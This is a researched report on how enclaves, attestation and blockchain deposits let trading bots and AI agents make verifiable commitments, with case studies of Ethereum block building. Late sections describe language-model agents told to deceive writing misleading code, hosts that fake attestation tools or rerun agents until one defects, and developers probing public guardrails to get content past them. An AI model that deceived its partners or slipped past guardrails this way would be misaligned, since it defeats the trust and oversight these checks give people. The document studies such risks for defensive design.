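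*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* concludes that agents also need proof of who controls the machine. Azure and AWS provide a signature as proof. Google publishes its firmware but doesn't sign a statement of custody for ordinary TDX machines, so someone could run the same firmware at home and produce an identical-looking quote. Intel has designed a way for any hosting company to vouch for its machines but hasn't released the tools. Every network that responded publicly to the attacks either added controls on who could join or already had them.

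Oasis has its validators check quotes repeatedly and publish the result on the ledger, along with the operator's identity. The operator can then lose money for misbehaving. Other agents don't need to understand the quote, but they have to trust a majority of the validators.

### A contract that holds deposits

A contract can use deposits to support agreements about moves that happen outside the blockchain, such as Tennenholtz's programmers opening their disks to the public:

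1. Both owners read the contract's public code and lock a deposit D in it.
2. Each encrypts its agent's program for the contract and submits it.
3. Once the ledger has both programs, an enclave gives each one the other's text. If either program refuses the deal, the contract returns both deposits.
4. If both accept, the contract sets a deadline, counted in blocks.
5. At the deadline, an agreed source reports whether each disk is open. The contract returns the deposits of owners who kept their word and destroys the others.

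Neither owner can read the other's program before choosing their own, so nobody gains by submitting second. The contract should also return an owner's deposit if the other owner never makes one.

How large D has to be depends on the source of the reports. Let d be the chance that it catches a defector and e the chance that it wrongly accuses an owner who cooperated. With the usual payoffs and a partner who cooperates, cooperating earns 3 − eD and defecting earns 5 − dD. Defecting brings no gain if

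D ≥ 2/(d − e)

If the source catches 90% of defectors and falsely accuses 10% of honest owners (d = 0.9, e = 0.1), a deposit of 2.5 is enough, and an honest owner loses 0.25 of it on average. With d = 0.5 and e = 0.4, the deposit must be 20 and the average loss is 8, so owners are better off staying out for a payoff of 1. The smallest sufficient deposit is worth locking up only if d is at least twice e.

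### Information from outside the blockchain

A contract can read its own state, balances on its blockchain, the block number and any messages sent to it. It can't read a disk or a website, so someone has to supply that information, usually through a service called an oracle.

An example contract in Oasis's documentation accepts prices only from a particular attested program. This gives users confidence about which program sent a price, but not that the website where the program found it was correct. Information about another blockchain can have the same problem. In a second example, an agent in an enclave gets its account balance from an outside provider. The instructions include a warning that this setup relies on trusting the provider, and they recommend software that lets the agent verify the other blockchain's records itself.

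The ledger helps against cloned agents if everyone consults it. Column can register one public key for its agent in a contract on the ledger and record there that it has promised its disk to Row. A second copy of the agent then can't promise the same disk to someone else through that contract. The ledger wouldn't show a promise made privately or on another blockchain.

Information can also leak out. Oasis warns that a contract's running time and gas use can reveal private data, so a contract should do similar amounts of work whether the agents accept or refuse. An enclave can delete a secret program after a failed deal, but a ledger keeps the encrypted copy permanently, and anyone who later obtains the key can read it. Owners with valuable secrets should send their programs directly to the enclave and put only a hash on the ledger.

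### Whoever orders the transactions

Sun and colleagues argue that research on cooperative AI should use blockchain-based commitments more. Much of that research assumes a trustworthy central mediator, whereas blockchains already enforce commitments between programs that compete for large sums. The paper relies on examples rather than new experiments with agents. Five of its six authors worked for the Ethereum Foundation or Flashbots, a company that works on Ethereum trading.

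In one example, two cars at a junction follow a shared random signal. Sometimes one car is supposed to proceed with caution while the other stops. The cautious car gets a payoff of 6, but would get 7 by going fast. If its owner has locked up a deposit worth more than 1 and would lose it by disobeying, obeying gives the higher payoff.

The cars could instead inspect each other's programs, as in program equilibrium. But an owner might alter the car so that it misreads "caution" as "fast", possibly without changing the program the other car inspects. An owner could also bribe whoever produces the signal. A car that follows honest signals averages about 4.3, while one that always has priority gets 7, so the owner would gain from any bribe below about 2.7 each time. Since the signal is random, no single result would prove that it was rigged.

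Blockchains have a similar weak point, because somebody decides the order of the transactions in each block. That party can read the waiting transactions, simulate their effects, and insert its own before or after them. The profit available this way is called maximal extractable value, or MEV. In an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, a bidder who offers 100 against a rival's 60 should pay 60. But a seller who sees the bids first can add a false one at 99 and collect 99. Sun and colleagues expect similar behaviour wherever AI agents coordinate through contracts or shared signals.

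Encrypting the trades in a confidential contract should make them harder to exploit, but it isn't enough if a host can run the contract privately. Jean-Louis and colleagues showed that a validator on Secret Network could try out encrypted trades on its own enclave, watch how they changed an exchange's public balances, and then place its own trade first. Preventing this requires the check in Ekiden's last step, which withholds every result until the ledger has fixed the order of transactions.

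Even then, a validator can leave out a message without reading it. If the deposit contract requires Row's evidence by a certain block, Column could bribe validators to exclude it until the deadline passes. A longer deadline makes this more expensive, because Column has to bribe the producer of every block before it, but it also keeps both deposits locked up for longer.

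## What has enclave block building on Ethereum shown?

A few firms called builders decide the order of most transactions on Ethereum. They see valuable trades before they happen and could copy them. Since 2021, Flashbots has worked on moving transaction ordering into enclaves, and in November 2024 it helped launch a network of attested builders. Automated traders with real money at stake could then choose between a builder whose program they could verify and builders they had to trust.

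### How a builder can take a trade

Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, and most blocks come about like this:

1. A searcher's software spots an opportunity, such as a token that is cheaper on one exchange than on another. It puts the necessary transactions into a bundle, along with a bid for including them.
2. A builder collects bundles from many searchers, tests them, and assembles the most valuable block it can.
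3. Builders bid against each other to have the next validator use their block.
4. The validator publishes the winning block, and the winning builder keeps whatever its block earned above its bid.

The builder has to run a bundle to find out whether it succeeds, so it can see how the searcher's trade works. It can then leave out the searcher's transactions and make the trade itself. Doing so means giving up the searcher's bid, which the searcher normally pays only if its own trade goes through.

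*Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* models this choice. Suppose a trade is worth 100 to a searcher, and a builder that copied it could capture 74. Competition with other searchers would lead the searcher to bid 60, but it could also bid 74 so that the builder has nothing to gain by copying. The payoffs are as follows, with the searcher's first:

| | Builder honours the auction | Builder copies the trade |
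|---|---|---|
| **Searcher bids 60** | 40, 60 | 0, 74 |
| **Searcher bids 74** | 26, 74 | 0, 74 |

If the builder copies a share ε of such trades, a searcher who bids 60 for a trade worth 100 makes an average profit of 40(1 − ε). Bidding 74 secures a profit of 26, which is better if ε exceeds 35%. This comparison ignores that a higher bid also wins more often. In general, for a trade worth v, a competitive bid β and a copyable share γ of the trade's value, the cutoff for ε is (γv − β)/(v − β).

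The builder collects 74 from this trade if the searcher fears being copied, and 60 otherwise. But searchers can take their bundles to other builders, so a builder that could prove it won't copy trades might attract more bundles. A promise can't prove this, because the builder decides whether to copy a trade after reading the bundle.

### From two enclaves to one

Flashbots' *MEV-SGX* proposed a solution in 2021, when miners still produced Ethereum's blocks by solving computational puzzles. Both sides would run an SGX enclave:

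1. The searcher's and miner's enclaves attest to each other and exchange public keys.
2. The searcher creates a complete block that contains its trade. Its enclave confirms that the block is valid and calculates how much it pays the miner.
3. The searcher's enclave encrypts the block for the miner's enclave. It also sends the miner the expected profit and a hash to work on.
4. The miner chooses the most profitable offer and solves the puzzle for that hash without seeing the block.
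5. The miner's enclave decrypts the block only after it receives the solution.

The miner's enclave prevents the miner from copying the searcher, and the searcher's enclave protects the miner from a flood of worthless blocks. Flashbots pointed out that a miner who receives an invalid block knows the searcher has broken its own enclave, but a searcher can't tell whether a miner has done the same.

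The design also made it hard to combine several searchers' trades, because each searcher had to propose a full block. And it relied on the effort of solving the mining puzzle, which gave a miner good reason to publish a solved block at once rather than copy the trade and start again. Flashbots recognised that this incentive would disappear when Ethereum replaced mining with validators, which happened in 2022.

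The next designs put the builder itself in an enclave. Flashbots reported building blocks inside SGX in March 2023 and inside Intel TDX by May 2024. *Building Secure Ethereum Blocks on Minimal Intel TDX Confidential VMs* describes a minimal virtual machine with a stripped-down operating-system kernel and a proxy for attested connections. A builder in an enclave can read everyone's bundles and merge them. Searchers no longer have to prove anything about their software, because the builder can run each bundle.

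Flashbots also had a broader plan called SUAVE (Single Unified Auction for Value Expression). *SUAVE smart contract programming model* (Miller, 2023) describes a platform where anyone could write the rules of a market as a confidential smart contract, which enclaves called kettles would run. One contract might build blocks by testing every bundle separately, sorting the bundles by value, and running them again in that order. Someone who disliked the rule could copy the contract, change it, and try to persuade users to switch.

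Miller proposed different levels of security for running kettles. The most open would accept anyone with suitable hardware. A safer one would accept only approved cloud companies, which have a reputation to protect. The safest would divide each computation among several machines, so that breaking into one would reveal nothing. The system could move between levels as researchers find or fix vulnerabilities.

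By early 2026, Flashbots' *decentralized building* described SUAVE as the last stage of a long roadmap, when machines anywhere in the world can join in building a block. In the first stage, which Flashbots said it was only starting to reach, several operators share private transactions by means such as TEEs, so they still produce the same block if one of them fails.

### Auctions for users' trades

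Ordinary users' transactions are valuable to searchers too. A large purchase on one exchange pushes up the price there, and a searcher can profit by trading immediately afterwards, a practice called backrunning. In an order-flow auction, searchers bid for this opportunity and the user gets part of the proceeds.

In MEV-Share, Flashbots' version, the user chooses which hints about the transaction to reveal, and searchers bid to place a trade right after it. The winner has to give the user a significant share of the profit. More detailed hints help searchers find profitable trades but also make it easier to trade ahead of the user.

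Enclaves can avoid this compromise. In *Searching in TDX*, Bakhtin, Erdmann and colleagues describe running searchers' software inside TDX virtual machines. Flashbots' *Enabling TEE searching for Protect fast mode* explains that searchers in such a sandbox can receive the whole transaction without exposing the user to front-running. As with the loader that searches hospital records, the user relies on the sandbox to contain the searcher's program, so nobody has to check its trading strategy.

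### How BuilderNet works

BuilderNet opened to the public on November 26, 2024. According to BuilderNet, two firms were building 90% of Ethereum's blocks at the time. The first operators were Flashbots, Beaverbuild (one of those two firms), and the infrastructure company Nethermind. Flashbots shut down its own centralised builders on December 5, apart from a few backups, according to its post *Migrating to BuilderNet*.

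In the original design, each operator ran the same open-source builder in a TDX virtual machine. BuilderNet's *Verifiable system integrity* says the measurements covered the bootloader, operating-system kernel and services, and that BuilderNet published a list of accepted values. In *Questions about BuilderNet Block‑Building, Refund Rule, and TEE Guarantees*, a forum thread begun by a user called 82y31, the BuilderNet team explained how a searcher could check a node:

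1. The searcher builds the virtual machine from public source code and confirms that its measurements match the published ones.
2. It connects to the node and verifies the node's quote.
3. Over that connection, it receives the node's TLS certificate. The matching private key never leaves the enclave.
4. It sends its bundles only to a server that can prove it holds that key.

Users didn't have to do any of this. BuilderNet's *How to send orderflow* says that transactions sent through MEV-Share or Flashbots Protect, a service for ordinary users, go to BuilderNet automatically. These users rely on Flashbots to send their transactions to the right program.

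BuilderNet's nodes share every transaction by default and coordinate their bids, so they try to outbid rival builders but not each other. An operator can refuse transactions from certain addresses but can't add private trading software to its node. Operators needed permission to join and earned nothing from running a node. These terms made BuilderNet attractive to searchers but gave a profitable builder little reason to join.

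When the nodes win a block for less than it is worth, they refund part of the difference. Flashbots' *Refund rule* bases each refund on how much the block would lose without that sender's bundles. If μᵢ is this contribution, up to the amount the sender bid, v is the value of the block and c is the payment to the validator, sender i's refund is

μᵢ / Σμ × min(v − c, Σμ)

where Σμ adds up everyone's contributions.

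Suppose two searchers bid 5 and 6 ETH, Ethereum's currency, for the same arbitrage, and two others bid 1 and 4 ETH for the same liquidation (closing a loan whose collateral has lost too much value). The best block includes the higher bid for each and is worth 10 ETH. The winning arbitrage bid contributes 1 ETH, because the rival bid of 5 could replace it, and the winning liquidation bid contributes 3 ETH for the same reason. If the validator gets 6 ETH, the remaining 4 ETH refunds both winners' contributions in full. If the validator gets 8 ETH, only 2 ETH remains, so each winner gets back half of its contribution.

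Under this rule, a searcher never gains by bidding more than a trade is worth to it. But the rule doesn't always return everything the builder saves. If two searchers bid $100 and $99 for the only trade in a block, and the validator accepts $81, the builder refunds $1 to the winner and keeps $18.

Attesting to the builder also doesn't guarantee that a refund will arrive. In the forum thread, the team said refunds went out every few months. Flashbots' 2026 roadmap still listed sharing rewards without central computation as future work.

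### What traders did

Titan and Beaverbuild each had about 40% of the market when Beaverbuild closed its own builder in mid-2025 and began moving its customers to BuilderNet. If protection from copying had been the traders' main concern, BuilderNet should have gained from this. *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026) uses public blockchain data to track where the customers went.

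Many of the most valuable sources of transactions didn't stay with BuilderNet. Maestro, a trading bot that handles users' orders, switched its preference to Titan around February 2026. The trader jaredfromsubway had worked exclusively with Beaverbuild but started sending bundles to all the large builders. Beaverbuild's trading affiliate stayed with BuilderNet, and the affiliate's share of trading declined.

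Rated's *PBS Landscape* gives a snapshot from mid-2026, covering about 7,050 blocks, or roughly one day:

| Builder | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| Titan | 50.6% |
| BuilderNet | 29.9% |
| Quasar | 15.5% |

BuilderNet's position was weaker than its share of blocks suggests. Rosenmayr and Samadi found that Titan received 80–85% of builders' total surplus (what they have left after paying validators but before any later refunds). BuilderNet also won some of its blocks by paying validators more than the blocks were worth. During a wave of such subsidies that ended in early 2026, the node run by Flashbots accounted for 60–85% of the total subsidy.

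Rosenmayr and Samadi suggest that traders left because BuilderNet was slower and couldn't offer custom services. Blockchain data show where the traders went but not why, and the investment firm that published the analysis owns part of Titan's parent company. Still, the traders' departure shows that attestation wasn't enough to keep them.

BuilderNet also didn't rely on attestation alone to keep attackers out. In October 2025, TEE.fail demonstrated its attack on a BuilderNet node in a laboratory. Flashbots replied that the real network was safe because its operators could only use approved cloud services, which prevented physical access to the machines. It added that a forged attestation quote wouldn't be enough to join, because the network also checked each node's internet address against a list.

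A December 2025 release still included TDX measurements (BuilderNet, 2025), but BuilderNet now says that its nodes are not running in TEEs while it moves to a new security model, though its routing and backrunning services still are. For now, attestation doesn't stop a node's operator from reading and copying the bundles the node receives.

### Would builders cheat without an enclave?

Searchers who catch a builder copying their trades can stop using it, so fear of losing future business might deter builders from copying. In July 2026, nuConstruct's *Builders' Defection and Incentive Compatibility* tried to calculate whether that fear would be enough.

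The estimates come from *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions*, a companion paper by the same team. It covers 2.2 million Ethereum transactions from September 2024 to August 2025, in which searchers extracted $168.5 million and paid $101.3 million of it in tips. For each trade, the possible gain from copying is γv − b, where b is the searcher's bid, or zero if the bid is higher than γv. Here are the results by type:

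| Type of trade | Share a copier could capture (γ) | Tips paid | Extra gain from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich (trading just before and after a user) | 0.95 | $57.8 million | $7.3 million |
| Naked arbitrage (exploiting price differences between exchanges) | 0.74 | $18.3 million | $24.3 million |
| Liquidation | 0.88 | $7.0 million | $12.4 million |
| Backrun | 0.70 | $18.3 million | $5.5 million |

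The gains total about $49 million, nearly half of all tips. About $23 million of this was in BuilderNet, where the enclave was supposed to prevent copying.

To find out whether builders would risk their reputation for these sums, nuConstruct compared two payoffs. Copying brings a gain Δ now. With probability p, searchers notice and leave for good, and the builder loses its honest income of π a month. If the builder values a dollar next month at δ dollars today, it has no reason to copy as long as

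Δ ≤ p × π × δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ m/(m + p), where m = Δ/π

For Titan, Δ is $9.01 million and π is $2.25 million, so m is 4. If p is 10%, δ must be at least 4/4.1, or 0.976 a month, which is 0.74 a year. Titan's owners would stay honest if they valued a dollar a year from now at 74 cents or more. If p is 1%, they would have to value it at 97 cents or more.

nuConstruct concludes that every major builder without a TEE has a reason to cheat. It argues that searchers have only a 1–10% chance of noticing, because having a trade copied looks the same to them as losing an auction. But even at 10%, Titan would stay honest unless its owners were unusually impatient, so for Titan the conclusion depends on detection being close to the bottom of that range.

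The formula also compares a year of gains with a month of income, as if Titan could copy a whole year's trades at once and face a single risk of detection. If Titan was active in all 12 months, its average gain was about $0.75 million a month, and m falls from 4 to 0.33. The same condition applies to a builder that copies trades every month until searchers catch it. Using the monthly gain changes the results considerably:

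| Chance of detection | Required yearly value of δ, using the year's gain | Using the monthly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.70 |

nuConstruct's figures are about right if p is the chance that searchers notice at some point during a whole year of copying. With p at 10% a year, for example, the required δ is 0.77. If p is the chance of detection in each month, reputation is a much stronger deterrent than the study suggests.

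### How reliable are the estimated gains?

The gains come from a model, and nuConstruct doesn't report any actual copying. The estimates of γ also depend on an assumption about why searchers bid as they do. In naked arbitrage, for example, bids rise as a share of the trade's value and then level off at about 74%, which the companion paper interprets as the bid that discourages copying.

If that were right, searchers with valuable trades would bid just enough to leave a copier no extra gain. Yet the paper says a small number of high-value trades account for most of the $49 million. Some of those searchers may have bid less because their trades were harder to copy than average for their type. The estimate for liquidations is especially doubtful. The paper says complex liquidations require proprietary infrastructure and should have a γ far below 1, but it estimates 0.88 from a small, noisy sample.

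The study's main evidence that enclaves change behaviour comes from BuilderNet. Searchers there paid a value-weighted average of 12.3% of their trades' value in bids, the lowest share of any major builder. nuConstruct's explanation is that searchers trusted the enclave, so they didn't need high bids to protect themselves. It adds that they sent BuilderNet the trades most exposed to copying.

These two findings aren't independent, because low bids automatically increase the estimated gain from copying. With a γ of 0.74, a $100 trade adds $7 to the total if the bid is $67, and $61.70 if the bid is $12.30. BuilderNet's low average could also come from a few large trades that faced little competition. Naked arbitrage and liquidations made up 98% of BuilderNet's estimated gain.

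Searchers chose where to send their trades, so a comparison between builders can't separate the effect of the enclave from the effect of differences in the trades. The refund rule makes the low bids harder to interpret, because Flashbots expected refunds to encourage searchers to bid closer to the full value. The later moves to Titan suggest that many important traders weren't very worried about copying, or that other services mattered more to them.

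Timing also complicates the comparison, because BuilderNet existed for only part of the year and Beaverbuild moved its business there during the same period. The study counts Beaverbuild as a builder without a TEE, which puts the possible gains outside enclaves at $26 million. Without Beaverbuild, the figure is $16 million.

nuConstruct has a commercial interest in the result. It recommends several remedies, including TOOL, a system that processes transactions in TEEs and builds blocks across many operators. Rosenmayr and Samadi (2025), in *Backing nuConstruct*, call TOOL the company's flagship product and announce their firm's part in a $6 million investment. The formula and figures are public, so readers can check the calculations themselves, but the company benefits if they conclude that reputation doesn't work.

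### What searchers can't verify about each other

In BuilderNet's original design, searchers checked the builder's program, but the builder only had to test their bundles. This resembles a game in which one player moves first with a visible program and the others choose their best replies. It is easier to arrange than program equilibrium, because the enclave only has to hold one mediator, the builder, to its commitment, and the searchers' programs don't have to recognise the builder's or match a shared text.

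Enclave block building does nothing to help searchers cooperate with each other. When two searchers want the same trade, each can improve its chance of winning by raising its bid, but if both do so, more of the profit goes to the validator. Flashbots describes searchers who keep their bids low because a higher bid would provoke rivals to raise theirs, reducing everyone's margins. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which repeated dealings sustain cooperation. If searchers could verify each other's bidding programs, they might be able to keep bids low even in a single auction, at the validators' expense.

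## What changes when the attested agent is a language model?

CliqueBot is a few lines long, and anyone who reads it knows what it will do. An agent built on a language model chooses its moves by running text through billions of weights, which are numbers set during training. A loader can hash the weights like any other file, but nobody can find a rule about cooperation by reading them.

### What the measurement has to cover

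The weights are only one part of such an agent. Its host could change the agent's behaviour through any part that the attestation leaves out:

| Part of the agent | What the host could do if it isn't attested |
|---|---|
| Weights | Substitute another model or a retrained version |
| System prompt (the model's standing instructions) | Tell the same model to deceive its partner |
| Tools | Add new actions, or feed the model false information |
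| Sampling settings | Make the model's answers more random |
| Surrounding program | Throw away the model's answer and send a different one |

The exact model version matters a great deal. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. An agent that accepts any model signed by a trusted developer could therefore find that an update has reversed its partner's behaviour.

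If the owner keeps the system prompt secret, a hash of it in the quote lets a verifier detect any change to the prompt but not read it. Duclaux and colleagues give a similar example of partial transparency, in which agents know little more than that they share a base model.

Sampling settings matter because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software picks one, usually at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. As with the agreed coin flip, a host could start several copies and present one that defects. With ten copies of a model that cooperates 90% of the time, the chance of at least one defection is 65%. Random numbers generated jointly by both sides would prevent this.

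Many agents send text to a model on a company's servers instead of holding the weights themselves. The enclave can then prove which service it contacted, but not which model answered. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, came across this problem while using Claude Fable 5 to make 81 decisions. The model's safety filters wrongly blocked eight of the requests, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Glass knew about the substitution, but another agent might not.

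### Why a matching measurement doesn't predict the move

Suppose the quote covers every part of the agent, and Row finds that Column's agent is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots would cooperate because they are programmed to cooperate with exact copies of themselves, but two copies of a language model have no such rule and may both defect.

Reading the weights wouldn't help Row. Lin and colleagues call this a "representational bottleneck". One network would need an enormous input layer to take in another's weights, and an even larger one if the other network had to read its weights in return. Many different sets of weights can also produce the same behaviour, because reordering a network's internal units changes its list of weights but not what it does.

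Row could test the model instead, but its behaviour may change with the situation. Affonso found that the newest Google models cooperated throughout repeated games but always defected when punishment became impossible. A single Prisoner's Dilemma has no later round for punishment, so cooperation in repeated games is weak evidence that a model will cooperate in a single game.

Telling each model how closely it matches the other player may help them cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for their similarity to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma. At least six cooperated more as the score rose, from never at 0% to always at 100%. Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players.

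The score in this experiment was only stated in the prompt, not attested. Each result came from only ten samples, and a model that defects a quarter of the time would still cooperate in all ten about 6% of the time.

### Do models act on an attestation result?

Stephenson and colleagues designed a way to sell an invention inside an enclave, which they call an NDAI zone. The design works only if the seller's agent is willing to reveal the invention there. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether language models would do so. An earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy had given them reason for doubt, because models that were offered NDAI zones exchanged fewer messages and formed weaker alliances.

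In the new experiment, a buyer's agent asked a seller's agent about its invention. The seller's agent received one of four kinds of information:

1. A statement that it was not in a TEE
2. A statement that it was in a TEE
3. The same statement, plus a tool that reported a successful attestation
4. The same statement, plus a tool that reported a failed attestation

Bottazzi and Park used ten models and ten inventions and ran each combination five times at a temperature of 0.3, which made 2,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each reply from 0, for revealing nothing, to 1, for revealing everything. These are the averages for all ten models and for three of them:

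| | Told no TEE | Told TEE | Attestation passes | Attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All ten models** | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |

On average, an unsupported sentence about a TEE raised disclosure by 0.142, and a successful attestation added only 0.023. The effect of a successful attestation varied widely between models. Seven revealed more, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 revealed less. Every model revealed less after a failed attestation, from 40% less for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% less for Grok 4.

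To compare models, Bottazzi and Park divide the effect of the attestation by the combined size of its effect and the effect of the sentence:

index = A / (|C| + |A|)

Here C is the change in disclosure when the prompt says there is a TEE, and A is the further change when the attestation passes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.403/(0.053 + 0.403), or about 0.88, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores about −0.60. The index compares the two effects without measuring how large they are, so Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.60 even though a successful attestation raised its disclosure by only 0.039.

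The replies varied widely even when the model, instructions and temperature were fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores after a successful attestation had a standard deviation of 0.31, partly because the inventions differed.

The experiment didn't use a real TEE or a real attestation. Bottazzi and Park wanted to save time and money, and they point out that outsiders couldn't read the replies in a real NDAI zone. Running the judge inside the enclave and releasing only its scores might solve this problem. They also treat disclosure as a sign that the model believes it is secure, but a model might believe this and still withhold details as a bargaining tactic.

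A model that reveals everything when a tool returns "true" could be tricked by a dishonest host that supplies the tool. Ordinary code inside the enclave can check the signature and measurement in a quote exactly, so there is little reason to leave this check to the model.

### Models that write programs for each other to read

Owners can avoid the problem of unreadable weights by having a language model write a short program and attesting to that program instead of the model. The other agent can then read the code, and the model that wrote it no longer influences the move. This requires models that can understand programs as well as write them.

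In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models understand code, using 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84.2% when random strings replaced every name. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict.

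An agent deciding whether to cooperate faces a harder question, because it has to know how a program will treat the agent itself. The programs in the test also came from a public research library, so the programmers had no reason to disguise a defection.

In a second experiment, Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten successive matches and could read the opponent's previous program before writing each new one. Some agents were told to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where useful. All the agents ran on the same model, but code meant to mislead its reader was common only among those told to deceive. These agents took a few points from the cooperative ones.

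Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate which types would spread through a population. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over. In a coin-collecting game, where a player loses points when the other takes their coins, the agents that maximised their own score always won.

These results are limited evidence about program equilibrium, because each match lasted ten rounds and programs could reward and punish earlier moves without reading any code. Programs also used their opponent's code much less after the first match.

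Lin and colleagues tested o4-mini on games where both players want the same outcome. In three coordination games, its programs quickly reached the best possible result. In a harder game, where two agents had to collect food together, performance was unstable and some programs crashed. Neither player could gain by cheating in any of these games, so the results don't show whether visible code prevents cheating.

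Glass replaced the programs with plain-language documents. One player has 60 units, and a language model reads both players' documents and applies that player's strategy to decide whether to split the units equally or keep them all. Nine strategies played each other and themselves in both roles. Mirror, which shares only with strategies that would share with it, scored highest at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking scored 40.4.

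When two copies of Mirror meet, they can consistently both share or both take. DupocBot settles a similar question with a mathematical proof, but here the outcome depended on the model reading the documents, Claude Opus 4.6, which chose sharing. Two agents using such documents would therefore have to attest that they use the same interpreter, as well as attesting to their documents. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 of the 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5, with its substitute, did so in 78. But the rules banned secret handshakes, and an owner with money at stake might write a document to mislead the interpreter.

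All three papers gave the players each other's true code or documents, without attestation.

### Attesting to a program that limits the model

Another approach is to let the model make decisions but attest to a small fixed program that controls what it can do. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a working version for chatbots. A guardrail is software that checks a model's inputs, outputs or tool calls and blocks those that break a rule. The system works like this:

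1. An enclave starts a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail, and the hardware measures both.
2. The developer loads a private agent into the wrapper. The measurement doesn't cover this agent.
3. A user sends a message, and the wrapper passes it through the guardrail and the agent.
4. The enclave returns the response with a quote that contains the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the message and response.
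5. The user checks the quote against the public code.

The prototype used real attestation on AWS Nitro. The researchers altered the guardrail's code ten times, the attestation quote 100 times and the response 100 times, and verification caught every change. Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower. The paper reports an average of 34%, which matches the average of the two content-safety measurements; the average of all four measurements is 30%. Producing a quote took another 98 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server, mainly because the enclave has to keep all its software in memory.

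The agent's model, GPT-5.1, and one of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, both ran on outside services. The quote shows that the wrapper called these models, but not which weights produced the answers.

The researchers warn that their system doesn't prove an agent is safe. In their test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can practise against it in private until something gets through. If the wrapper has a flaw, the unmeasured agent might bypass the guardrail. To reduce this risk, they suggest letting developers load only prompts, not executable code.

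A fixed rule about actions is easier to enforce than a judgement about text. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model could negotiate while ordinary code makes the move:

```
terms = the deal that the model has negotiated
if the other agent's quote is valid
   and its measurement is on my allowlist
   and terms are within my owner's limits
   and both sides have accepted terms:
    sign "cooperate"
else:
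    sign "defect"
```

The model has no access to the signing key, so it can't accept a deal and then defect. A different prompt or an unlucky random choice could still produce bad terms or no deal. But if the model's output can't change the few lines of code surrounding it, the other agent only needs to understand those lines, not the weights, to know what will happen once both sides accept.

For actions that need more than a signature, the program also has to control the agent's tools. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes cMCP, an open-source gateway for agents that connect to tools through the widely used Model Context Protocol. An enclave checks every tool call against a written policy, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it. The attestation includes a hash of the policy, so the operator can't change the policy unnoticed. The attestation doesn't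 yet cover the server that runs the tool, so the agent could still receive a false answer to a permitted request.

### Can two agents check each other with TRACE?

cMCP produces its evidence in a format called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the security company OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute developed this draft standard and introduced it in June 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026) took over its governance in August.

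A TRACE record is a signed file about one agent. The example in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) describes a payments agent that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AMD hardware:

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model | Developer, name, version and a hash of the weights |
| Runtime | Type of processor and the measurement |
| Policy | Hash of the rules and whether the system enforces them |
| Tools | Number of calls and a hash of their transcript |
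| Build | The build tool and a hash |
| Appraisal | A verifier's verdict and the policy behind it |
| Key | A public key |

This covers most of what another agent would want to know. The example has no separate entries for the system prompt or sampling settings, though the measured software or the policy could include them. Claude's weights aren't public, so another agent would need Anthropic or somebody else it trusts to supply the expected hash.

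TRACE reuses existing standards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports that TRACE takes the roles of attester, verifier and relying party from RATS. Siddique of OPAQUE says another organisation's agent could check the evidence without trusting the operator.

Two agents could therefore exchange TRACE records, but *TRACE v0.1* doesn't describe a procedure for mutual attestation. The example record includes the time of issue but no nonce from the other agent and nothing that ties it to a particular connection. Each agent could ask the other to sign a fresh nonce with the record's key, but they would need an attested handshake like those designed for TLS to protect against a host that has extracted the key. The Linux Foundation says the first version focuses on current agent architectures and can evolve to suit multi-agent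 systems.

A valid record also doesn't show that an agent made good decisions. *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that TRACE doesn't record a model's internal reasoning or protect against side-channel attacks. TRACE's record of tool calls goes beyond a launch measurement, but standards for continuously checking a running program are still at an early stage. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* calls this area "largely undefined" and proposes a common design that includes AI workloads.

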